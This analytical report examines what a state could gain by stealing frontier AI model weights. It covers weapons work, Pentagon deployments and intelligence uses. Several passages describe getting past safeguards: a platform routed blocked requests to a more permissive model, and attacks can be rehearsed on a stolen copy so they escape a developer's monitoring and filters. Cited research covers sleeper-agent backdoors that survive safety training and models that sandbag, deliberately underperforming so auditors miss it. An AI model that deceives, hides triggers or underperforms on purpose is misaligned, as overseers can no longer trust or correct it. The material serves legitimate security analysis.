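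The gap is small on easy tasks because the best model cannot score above 100 per cent. On harder tasks the code has to get more things right during the same flight, so small differences in reliability compound. Suppose one model's code gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and another's 85 per cent of the time. On a ten-step task they succeed 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) and 20 per cent (0.85¹⁰) of the time, and on a 20-step task 36 and 4 per cent. The better model is about 1.1 times as likely to succeed on a one-step task, but nine times as likely on a 20-step task. Real steps are not independent of one another, but the payload results follow this pattern.

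The gap closes again on tasks that are too hard for every model. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys, and none completed the route with the heaviest GPS interference. When GPS dropped out, Opus 5 still finished about a third of its flights within five metres of the destination, while Kimi K3 ended well over 100 metres away. A thief would therefore gain most on moderately hard tasks, which the best model can sometimes do and the free one almost never can.

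Opus 5, which any customer can buy, beat both of the restricted Mythos models on the strike task, partly because of how it worked. It changed about 9 per cent of its code between launches, compared with 25 per cent for Mythos Preview, and was the only model to test its software in its own simulation before using a launch. A human engineer could impose the same habits on a weaker model. Anthropic thought that a person with web access and real test flights could fix most of the weaker models' mistakes, and called the results "a floor rather than a ceiling". A professional design bureau would probably lose less by using Kimi K3 than the table suggests. But its engineers would also get more out of Opus 5, so the tests can't show how much of the gap would remain.

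Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The 12 launches in a trial share code that the model keeps revising, so each setting's results are closer to those of five independent attempts than of 60. The difference between 20 and 17 per cent for the two Mythos models means little, but the difference between 47 and 1.6 per cent is hard to explain by chance.

The simulation is a more serious limitation. Its images are much simpler than real ones, which makes some of the work easier, though camouflage hides a vehicle better than it would in reality. Drones in service often have better cameras, and some have separate hardware for the part of the task the models failed at most. A simulated drone also has no worn motors or loose connections. Anthropic accepted that there is no substitute for testing hardware when a weapon has to work reliably on a battlefield.

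The tests also had no human baseline. Ukrainian drones can already fly the last few hundred metres by themselves once an operator has chosen the target, so people have solved a version of this problem. For a state with its own drone industry, the value of a stolen model depends on how much better it does than the state's existing engineers working with a free model, a combination Anthropic did not test.

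### Biology

Researchers at state-linked institutes also sought hosted American models for biological work that could serve either medicine or weapons. In May 2026 Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. When Claude's filters blocked requests, the platform's developer arranged to send them to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

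In another case, the filters limited a researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical and that one of its more capable models would have helped substantially more. Nobody outside the company can check this judgement, which reflects well on its safeguards. But Anthropic also admitted that its models had given real research assistance in other cases.

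Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and did not claim that the scientists meant any harm. It treated the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want these models and will evade controls to get them, not that Claude is about to cause a biological attack.

Theft could matter more here than in the conventional weapons cases, because the filters kept at least one researcher away from the stronger models. A state with the weights could train away the refusals and use the best model for everything. The institutes could make use of better advice because they already have the trained staff and laboratories that an amateur lacks. But the platform's users already had a more permissive model to fall back on, and Anthropic did not report how well that model performed. Anthropic's tests showed that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated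 user with dangerous research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance for its current models, which is a reason to worry about theft, but this does not show how much better a stolen model would be than a free one.

### The American nuclear weapons laboratories

The closest public parallel to a state holding a stolen frontier model is the United States government, which holds some legally. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for researchers at the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) describes a later project that used a licensed commercial model on classified computers with no outside connection. Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons.

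Aires Tide is a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Its designers combined AI with two supercomputers and 3D printing. NNSA (2026) reported that this was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. The work took five months (Sampson, *US engineers develop Aires Tide flight-test vehicle in five months*). NNSA's comparison doesn't separate the AI's contribution from that of 3D printing, which can save a lot of time on a one-off vehicle by itself.

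Aires Tide, too, still needed physical testing. NNSA dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an Army range in Utah. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* shows researchers preparing a half-scale version for release from a balloon. A vehicle that carries instruments is also much simpler to get right than a warhead.

American officials expect much more. The Washington Times (2025) quoted a nominee for a senior nuclear weapons post who thought AI could give "a continued advantage over U.S. adversaries" in designing and making nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) proposes building frontier-class models on the laboratory's own data, including results from weapons tests. It predicts faster weapons design, experiments and production. The document requests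 investment, so its predictions are better read as hopes than as results.

China would not get the results of American nuclear tests by stealing a commercial AI model. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear explosive tests before it stopped in 1992, while China carried out 45. China would have to fine-tune the stolen model on its own smaller record, or use that record to check the model's suggestions. A model that Los Alamos had trained on its test data would be far more valuable to steal, but it would be kept on a classified network rather than an AI company's servers.

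A weapons laboratory can also get useful work from an ordinary model. Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design* describes how Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory fine-tuned an open-source model on internal documents about one of its simulation programs. Given a hand-drawn diagram and a plain-language request, the model set up and ran thousands of simulations and produced a new design for a fusion target, the tiny capsule that the laboratory compresses in fusion experiments. The model operated the simulation program, which did the physics. Chinese laboratories have their own simulation programs and could connect Kimi K3 to them today. The demonstration did not compare the open model with a frontier one, so a stolen model might have found better designs or needed less supervision.

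### Are materials and testing the real limit?

People who doubt that AI matters much to weapons programmes often say that knowledge was never the main obstacle. The claim has good support in one case, nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), which draws on expert workshops held in 2025, concludes that a malicious actor's main bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material rather than dangerous knowledge. VCDNP (2025), the Vienna disarmament centre that co-hosted the workshops, holds the same view about non-state groups.

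China and Russia already have nuclear material, however, so this evidence does not settle how much a model could help them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reported that without classified information it is hard to assess how much AI models can help with weapons development, so it studied the security of nuclear facilities instead.

The American programme is better evidence about states. It has frontier models, classified data and some of the world's fastest computers, but it is still short of manufacturing capacity. In testimony to Congress in April, Williams (2026) requested $32.8 billion for 2027, an increase of 12 per cent, and said the agency needed to restore reliable production that it could scale up. The congressional auditor, GAO (2026), stressed the programme's reliance on unique facilities and a highly skilled workforce. In August, two months after the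 announcement of Aires Tide, *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* (Vigil, 2026) described a rocket flight that gave engineers real data on vibration during re-entry, which they needed to design non-nuclear parts for the first new American nuclear weapon in nearly 30 years.

A simple calculation shows why physical work limits what a theft could add. If design and software take up a share s of a programme's time, and a model makes that part k times faster, the programme takes

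(1 − s) + s/k

of its original time. Suppose a missile programme lasts ten years, of which three go on design and software. A free model that made this part three times faster would cut the programme to eight years. A stolen model that made it six times faster would cut it to seven and a half. Even an infinitely fast designer could not get it below seven. The theft would be worth six months in ten years.

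The formula assumes that the model doesn't shorten the other seven years. A better model might also reduce the number of failed tests. If it cut building and testing from seven years to five, that would save four times as much time as the extra speed in design. Los Alamos hopes for savings of this kind, and the Yemeni cell wanted the same when it asked Claude about its failed rocket. Nobody has published evidence that a frontier model saves more tests than a free one.

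Allison and Herzog think in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that knowledge matters more than is usually claimed. Much of it is tacit skill that people normally learn from experienced colleagues. They argue that AI could replace some of this skill and might also help a state produce nuclear material. In their worst case, frontier systems could rival whole weapons design teams within a few years. They expect established nuclear states to benefit too, perhaps with new types of warhead.

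Allison and Herzog also discuss Montgomery's contrary view that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as some did with earlier ones. They reply that AI is different because it is a general commercial product, so most states already have people who can use it. This is a good answer for software and calculations but a weaker one for workshop skills, since someone who is good at using a chatbot may never have machined a part to a fine tolerance.

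Allison and Herzog's mathematical model subtracts the world's ability to detect a secret programme from the state's ability to hide one, so a positive result favours the state. It starts at 20 for hiding and 50 for detection, which gives −30. But the starting values are assumptions, and so is the rapid growth of AI in some scenarios, so the model can't show whether the advantage will shift to the state. They present it as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast.

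Models can also help with some shortages of materials. Anthropic found a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau using Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses, including German-made magnetic sensors and several thousand solar wafers for spacecraft. Claude helped find intermediaries and drafted requests for quotes and tender documents. This office work doesn't require a frontier model, and it could not have produced uranium. But obtaining a part that is already on sale somewhere is partly research and paperwork.

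The claim that hardware is the limit is strongest for nuclear weapons and weakest for small drones. Drone parts are cheap and widely sold, and a team can crash a drone in the morning and fly another in the afternoon, so software makes up much more of the work. If software took 80 per cent of a one-year drone project, the free model would cut the project to about 5.6 months and the stolen one to about 4 months. The stolen model would save less than two months, but that is nearly 30 per cent of the time needed with the free model, compared with about 6 per cent for the missile. In a war where both sides keep changing their drones and their jamming, finishing even a few weeks ahead of the enemy can matter a great deal.

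## American military use of commercial models, and attacks prepared on a stolen copy

A state that steals an American model may get a copy of one the American military relies on. It could study the copy to learn how the model fails, then try to cause the same failures in the original. How useful that would be depends on which models the military runs, what inputs it gives them and how quickly it replaces them.

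### The models on Pentagon networks

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, grades its cloud networks by "Impact Level" (IL). IL5 holds sensitive but unclassified data. IL6 holds data classified up to secret, and IL7 holds highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

Most staff use commercial models through GenAI.mil, an IL5 platform launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It first offered Google's Gemini, then added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) described the military edition of ChatGPT as a tool for paperwork on planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms.

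Almost 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by early July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Many of them probably used it lightly. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports over 1.3 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months, an average of at most about 75 prompts per user, or three or four a week. One official complained that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox, and said that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so it and the official may define "agent" differently.

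Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Claude sorted and analysed intelligence in the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by Palantir. Anthropic's contract ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in February 2026 the company refused to replace those limits with a clause allowing all lawful uses. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed. In May the Pentagon agreed with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI products on its classified IL6 and IL7 networks.

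| Where | Data | Models | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Sensitive, unclassified | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | Planning, logistics, administration |
| Maven Smart System | Intelligence | ChatGPT and Grok, formerly Claude | Sorting and analysing intelligence |
| Other IL6 and IL7 systems | Secret and above | Products of the eight companies | Few public details |
| Venado supercomputer, Los Alamos | Nuclear weapons research | OpenAI's o3, as announced in 2025 | Research at the weapons laboratories |

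An adversary would gain the most from a copy of whatever model runs in Maven, because a system that analyses intelligence constantly processes the adversary's own messages, documents and photographs. Adversaries have little chance to influence a travel form.

### Why a copy helps an attacker

Someone who rents a model sees only its answers, but someone with the weights can also follow the calculations behind an answer and see which parts of a document influenced it. They can test an exact copy in secret, as many times as their chips allow. A navy that expected the Americans to sort its radio traffic with the model could find out which kinds of message the model treats as routine. An intelligence service could check whether the model classifies a forged memo as genuine before letting the Americans find it. It could also run the copy on public information to guess what answers American analysts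 were getting.

Secrecy matters because an attacker usually has to fail many times before finding an attack that works. Suppose it takes 500 attempts, and the developer notices 1 per cent of suspicious requests. The chance that all 500 go unnoticed is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. An attacker who practises on a stolen copy exposes only the final attempt, which has a 99 per cent chance of going unnoticed. The difference is smaller in practice because an attacker can spread requests over thousands of false accounts, as Alibaba did when copying Claude.

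An attacker could also develop an attack on a different model and hope that it works on the target. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that attacks developed on open models sometimes worked on closed ones, often on GPT-3.5 but rarely on Claude. But Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that such attacks carried over poorly and inconsistently across 13 open models.

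An attack built on one model seems much more likely to work on another if the two are similar. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), built images that made one model misbehave. The images almost never worked on other models, except very close relatives such as earlier and later versions of the same model. This makes a stolen copy much more useful for preparing attacks than an equally capable free model. Zou and colleagues suggested that their attacks worked better on OpenAI's models because one of the open models they used to develop the attacks was trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, a Qwen model trained on Claude's answers might be a slightly better stand-in for Claude than its size suggests, though nobody has shown this.

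If the Pentagon runs Nvidia's Nemotron models, an adversary can prepare attacks on them without stealing a copy, because Nvidia publishes the weights for download.

### What weakens the advantage

A stolen copy matches the model the military uses only until the military switches to a new version. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, the computer scientist Elbaum (2026) wrote that new frontier models come out every four to six months, and warned that the Pentagon's testing can't keep up. Classified networks may get new versions later, because someone has to carry each one in and approve it. Slower updates would give the military more time to test each version, but they would also keep an old stolen copy useful for longer.

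The military's model may also differ from the public one. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to fine-tune frontier models on fresh data from each theatre of war. Someone who stole a model from its developer would not have that data. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was a rejected draft and that the signed contract has no such clause. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. A variant with fewer refusals would still closely resemble the public model, so an attack prepared on one would have a fair chance of working on the other.

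Using several suppliers helps too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said relying on a single model had been a mistake. He was worried that the supplier might fall behind, but the argument also applies to theft. If two unrelated models read the same report, an attack prepared on a copy of one will probably not work on the other, and a disagreement between them would alert the analyst. But if one office uses ChatGPT and another uses Grok on different material, an attacker can still fool either office separately.

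Filters and monitoring around a model are separate programs, so a thief who took only the weights could not practise getting past them. This would hinder the thief, though perhaps not for long. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers knew how the defences worked, whereas a thief would have to steal that information as well or guess it.

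The attacker also has to get the text in front of the model and learn whether it worked. Elbaum described the Pentagon's classified deployments as air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks. An adversary can still write a misleading message and wait for the NSA to intercept it, but it will not see how the model interpreted the message or whether a human analyst ignored the model. GenAI.mil's lack of an inbox connection, which the official complained about, also protects it, because a hostile email reaches the model only if someone uploads it. The military will lose some of that protection when it gives its agents access to mail and files.

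### After a theft comes to light

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy, so it has to change what its customers use. The quickest step is to search its own copy for the weaknesses a thief is likely to find and adjust its filters to catch attacks that use them. Further training can remove particular weaknesses within days or weeks, but the resulting model still closely resembles the stolen one. Moving customers to an unrelated model protects them better, if one is ready. Training a replacement from scratch takes months, though a large developer is usually already developing its next model.

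The customers also have to know about the theft, but a developer worried about its reputation, or an intelligence service that doesn't want to reveal how it found out, may prefer to wait before telling them. Gekker and colleagues reported that their experts ranked better sharing of information about incidents second in importance, and response plans for AI incidents third in value for money.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best public evidence of how long it takes to replace a model. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products out within 180 days, by 2 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story in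 Spanish, reported in early October, about seven months after the order, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The Korean news site iNews24 attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

A theft would probably not take that long to deal with. Michael said that Maven had changed over "months ago", so the Pentagon can move an important system faster than the total suggests. Many users liked Claude and, as Federal News Network reported, were slow to give it up, but they would have less reason to resist a new version of the same model. Even a two-month change, though, would give an adversary a long time to use attacks it had already prepared. The Pentagon could shorten that time by switching the model off, if analysts can still do the work without it.

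### Can the thief trust the copy?

The Pentagon distrusted Claude even though it had bought the model legally. In September a divided appeals court accepted that the military might not be able to depend on Claude, given its built-in limits and the contract dispute with Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). A district judge in a parallel case had found no articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and that ruling still stands. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen Claude would have more reason to worry, because it could not ask Anthropic how the model worked and Anthropic would have no obligations to it.

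The danger is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the model meets a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a kind of document. The model might then insert a flaw into the code it writes, or quietly give worse answers. Developers can plant a backdoor deliberately, and other people may be able to do so by placing text where a developer will collect it for training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. A thief could therefore inherit a backdoor that even the developer didn't know about.

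Such traps have a precedent. In the early 1980s, after American officials learned which Western technologies the Soviet Union was trying to steal, the CIA let Soviet buyers obtain flawed chips, turbines and plans, according to Gus Weiss, the White House official who proposed the idea. There is no public evidence that an AI company has done anything similar with its weights. Doing so would be risky, because paying customers run the same model and could be harmed if someone else discovered the trigger. A developer is more likely to plant a harmless response that identifies the model as its own.

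Ordinary training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. When they trained the models on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. A thief who trained away a stolen model's refusals therefore couldn't be sure that the training had also removed a backdoor.

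Having the weights makes detection easier. Later in 2024 Anthropic showed that a simple test of a model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly when those same models were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and other kinds of backdoor might leave different signs. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a harder test, in which four teams examined a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. The three teams with the weights and the training data found the goal, but the team that could only put questions to the model did not. A thief would be somewhere in between, with the weights but probably not the training data.

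Newer work has not solved the problem. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, presented a scanner that can find triggers without knowing them in advance. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and the researchers tested it on models much smaller than a frontier one. In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify them. Further training on one correct example restored the models' full ability, but it sometimes improved normal models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

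There may also be a theoretical limit on detecting backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain simple models can be given backdoors that no efficient test will find, even with access to the weights. The proof does not cover large language models, but it is a reason not to treat a clean scan as a guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

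A cautious service would therefore test a stolen model before relying on it. A trigger could be something that appears only in real work, such as the name of a Chinese missile or the letterhead of a Russian ministry. Tests on harmless documents would miss it, so the service would have to use realistic secret material on an isolated network. It could also give the same tasks to a domestic model and examine where the two disagree. That comparison is least informative where the stolen model is much better, because many disagreements will then reflect only the difference in ability.

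Isolating a stolen model keeps it from sending secrets out, but its answers may still be wrong. The remaining risk depends on how easily the service can check them. Engineers can test whether an exploit opens the target computer and run guidance software in a simulator, although a subtle flaw might still get through. An analyst has no such check on a summary of 50,000 intercepts, since the purpose of the summary is to avoid reading them. For that work, a Chinese agency might reasonably prefer a somewhat weaker Chinese model, because its developer is subject to Chinese law enforcement.

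## What weights reveal about the developer: the case of gpt-oss

An intelligence service that doesn't trust a stolen model enough to use it can still study it for clues about the company that built it. Researchers have done this with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI published in August 2025. OpenAI keeps the weights of its main models secret and discloses little about how it trains them, so these researchers were in roughly the same position as someone who had stolen a model, with its weights but little information about its training.

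### What OpenAI disclosed and what the weights added

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers, that its knowledge ends in June 2024, and that its training took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The card is much vaguer about the training data, which it describes as trillions of tokens of text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge".

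*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) examines the part of the weights that represents the model's vocabulary. This part has a row of 2,880 numbers for each of the vocabulary's 201,088 tokens. Finke calculated the length of each row, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

About 936 rows were very short. Many training procedures shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a row that training never adjusts gets steadily shorter. Finke inferred that these tokens had probably never appeared in the training data, and suggested that their length could give a rough count of the training steps. If each step shrinks an unused row by a fraction d, a row that started with length L₀ has the length

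L = L₀ × (1 − d)^T

after T steps. The short rows had a length of about 2. If they had started at 54 and d were one in 100,000, OpenAI would have taken about 330,000 steps. But OpenAI has not published L₀ or d, and doubling d would halve the answer.

One reader objected that a row's length depends on many things, and that the reasoning fails if the model uses the same table to read tokens and to choose them, because training would then adjust the rows of unused tokens too. The weight count in the model card suggests that the tables are separate, since two tables would hold 2 × 201,088 × 2,880 weights, or 1.16 billion, which matches OpenAI's figure. The reader's doubt about how OpenAI shrinks weights during training is unresolved.

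The English words with the longest rows included "accordingly", "code" and "logic". Finke thought OpenAI might have finished training with coding problems, or that training might simply adjust such words strongly. The weights don't show which explanation is right.

Some Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites also had long rows. Their presence in the vocabulary did not prove that OpenAI had trained the models on them, so Finke tested whether the models could translate them. Because OpenAI has used essentially the same vocabulary since GPT-4o, Finke could also test GPT-5, whose weights are secret. These models receive each phrase as a single token and cannot work out its meaning from the characters, so a model that translates a phrase correctly was probably trained on text containing it.

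Finke asked five models about 50 such tokens, four times each. GPT-5 got about a third of them right every time and about 40 per cent wrong every time. Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate.

Finke called this strong evidence that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 and gpt-oss on phrases from adult websites. That seems fair, since a model is unlikely to guess an obscure phrase four times in a row. The evidence for where OpenAI got the phrases was weak. Models tended to give more correct answers about tokens that had more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code (a rank correlation of 0.448, where 1 is perfect agreement), but those phrases may be more common everywhere.

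The phrases have little intelligence value, but the method is more important because it was a way to get information about a closed model from a published one. A stolen model might likewise reveal something about its developer's later models.

### What a thief could read, estimate and test

An intelligence service with a stolen closed model could learn most of the kinds of details about it that OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss, and some kinds that OpenAI left out.

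| What the service wants to know | How it could find out | How firm the answer would be |
|---|---|---|
| Size, architecture and number format | Read them from the files | Exact |
| Running cost | Calculate it from the size and architecture | Good estimate |
| Languages | Examine the vocabulary, then test | Good |
| Cut-off date of the data | Ask about events month by month | Probably within a few months |
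| Fragments of the training data | Prompt the model and compare its answers with known texts | Strong for long word-for-word passages, weak otherwise |
| What the model can do | Test it, before and after further training | Good for the tasks tested |
| Training method | Look for traces, as Finke did | Weak |
| Full data sets and failed experiments | Weights do not contain them | None |

Gpt-oss shows how a model's weights can be used to estimate the hardware needed to run it. The larger model's file takes up 60.8 gibibytes (about 65 billion bytes), an average of about 4.5 bits per weight, so it fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The model uses only about 4 per cent of its weights for each token, because most of them belong to 128 "experts" per layer, of which it picks four. A service could use such figures to estimate how many copies of a stolen model its rival could run on a given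 number of chips.

Recovering the training data would be harder. *RECAP* (2025) reports that researchers extracted more than 2,000 passages of the first Harry Potter book from GPT-4.1, but fewer than 100 from the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. They recovered nothing substantial from books published too late to be in the training data. If larger models generally memorise more, a good deal of training text might be recoverable from a frontier model.

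An intelligence service would care more about material that the developer had paid for, such as problems and solutions written by scientists. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes a large-scale attempt to recover worked examples of this general kind from OLMo 2. The Allen Institute for AI had published the 939,000 examples it used, so the researchers could compare the model's output with the originals, which a thief could not do. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends trying the same extraction procedure on text that cannot have been in the training data. If the procedure seems to recover that text too, its other findings are unreliable.

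Tests of ability would probably be more useful. A customer who asks a hosted model for help with an attack may get a refusal and learn little about what the model could have done. In tests before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" risk level in both. A foreign service could run the same kind of tests on a stolen model to learn how well it ordinarily performs and how much further training could add.

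### The number OpenAI asked researchers not to publish

Developers treat even single facts about their models as secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked out the width of several OpenAI models by sending them paid requests (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). The width is the number of values a model uses to represent each token as it passes through the layers.

The model's last step turns those h values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A list may contain 100,000 scores, but each list is a combination of only h basic lists. Suppose researchers collect the lists for n different prompts as the rows of a matrix Q. The number of independent rows is normally

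rank(Q) = min(n, h),

so it grows with each new prompt until it reaches h and then stops. In a trial on an open model with a known width of 2,048, the count stopped at 2,048.

OpenAI confirmed that the researchers had found the correct width for all five models they tried. They published the widths of three older models that OpenAI had retired, but OpenAI asked them not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the technique or make it more expensive. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) nonetheless published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They put it at about 4,096 and obtained the estimate for less than $1,000.

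A model's width is often a clue to its total size, which OpenAI had also declined to disclose for GPT-4. Carlini and colleagues could recover the model's last layer as well. They saw no immediate practical consequences of doing so and no obvious way to extend the method to the other layers, all of which a thief with the weights would have.

### Why an intelligence service would want to know

A stolen model's size would help an intelligence service judge why its rival is ahead. Suppose a stolen American model performed as well as a Chinese model that used four times as many weights per token. Chinese officials could infer that the Americans had better methods or data, and that more chips alone might not close the gap. If the American model were better but also four times as large, more chips would look like a more promising way to catch up. Published test scores can't distinguish these explanations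 when the developer hides the model's size.

A service could also learn more precisely what its rival's agencies can do. Public comments on this are vague. Vincent reports that Emil Michael of the Pentagon said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. A service with a copy of ChatGPT could measure how well it translates a particular dialect or recognises a particular ship, but would still have to guess how much the Pentagon's own data, software and adjustments to the model improve its performance.

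Governments value this kind of knowledge. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA was taking a key role in the American government's voluntary programme for testing models. A foreign intelligence service cannot ask OpenAI to join such a programme, so it may have to steal a model to test it as thoroughly, especially if the model is not publicly available.

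The architecture gives some evidence of which research ideas worked. Gpt-oss alternates two patterns of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, and uses an unconventional version of one common component. A rival that found such choices in a frontier model could infer that a company with a huge research budget had probably tested and kept them, and could try them first. But developers also keep some choices out of habit, and OpenAI took many parts of gpt-oss from published research.

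Training data recovered from a model's weights could point to its developer's future plans. Fenkell (2026) argued in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that the data used to train and test frontier models shows developers' priorities and where American capabilities are heading. Fenkell works for Scale AI, which supplies such data and benefits if governments treat it as strategic. Still, a model that had memorised thousands of expert-written chip-design problems would be good evidence that its developer had paid for them.

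### Versions trained on government files

A model fine-tuned on government files could leak some of the government's secrets as well as the developer's. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* described a plan, reported in March 2026, for companies such as OpenAI and xAI to train military versions of their models in secure data centres. Models on classified networks could already read secret documents but had not been trained on them. The Pentagon intended to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. The account came from one defence official. Vincent's September article mentions "government-tuned" models without specifying the tuning data.

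*Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a system that lets American agencies train Nvidia's open Nemotron models themselves, using their own data on isolated networks, and keep the resulting weights. A spy who copied one of these versions could download the original from Nvidia and compare the two.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, from false facts about baking to risky financial advice, with their originals. Even on unrelated web text, the difference in internal activity between each model and its original pointed to the subject of the training. An AI agent given these clues was over 30 times better at identifying specific details than agents that could only chat with the models.

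Weights can also reveal exact training content. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) recovered implanted facts by comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to each next word. It also recovered a fictional person whom another AI model had accidentally written into the training data. Similarly, a model trained on an agency's files might reveal a name that appears in many reports, even if the agency never meant to teach it to the model.

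Other methods give only a rough idea of the data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the original and fine-tuned weights to pick out public web documents that resemble the training data. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on the selected documents scored 80 per cent, against 65 per cent for randomly chosen documents and 88 per cent for the expert benchmark. If the training data were secret, this method might reveal their subject but would not recover the reports themselves. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of subjects, but it requires samples from the source of the data, which a spy would probably not have.

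An agency can reduce the leakage by mixing unrelated text into its training data. In the study of 33 models, this removed most of the traces, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended material less well. An agency can also keep secret documents out of the weights by putting them in the prompt instead of training on them.

The studies used small models with narrow training, so a large model trained on many subjects might leak less about its training data. A spy would also have to steal the model from a classified network. But even the subject of the training data could be valuable. If Beijing stole a model trained mainly on reports about one class of Chinese submarine, it would learn what American analysts were watching.

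### What the weights leave out

Weights are the result of training and do not include the instructions for repeating it. The gpt-oss files, for example, do not contain the 2.1 million chip-hour figure that OpenAI reported, the training data sets, or a record of the failed experiments that showed researchers what to avoid.

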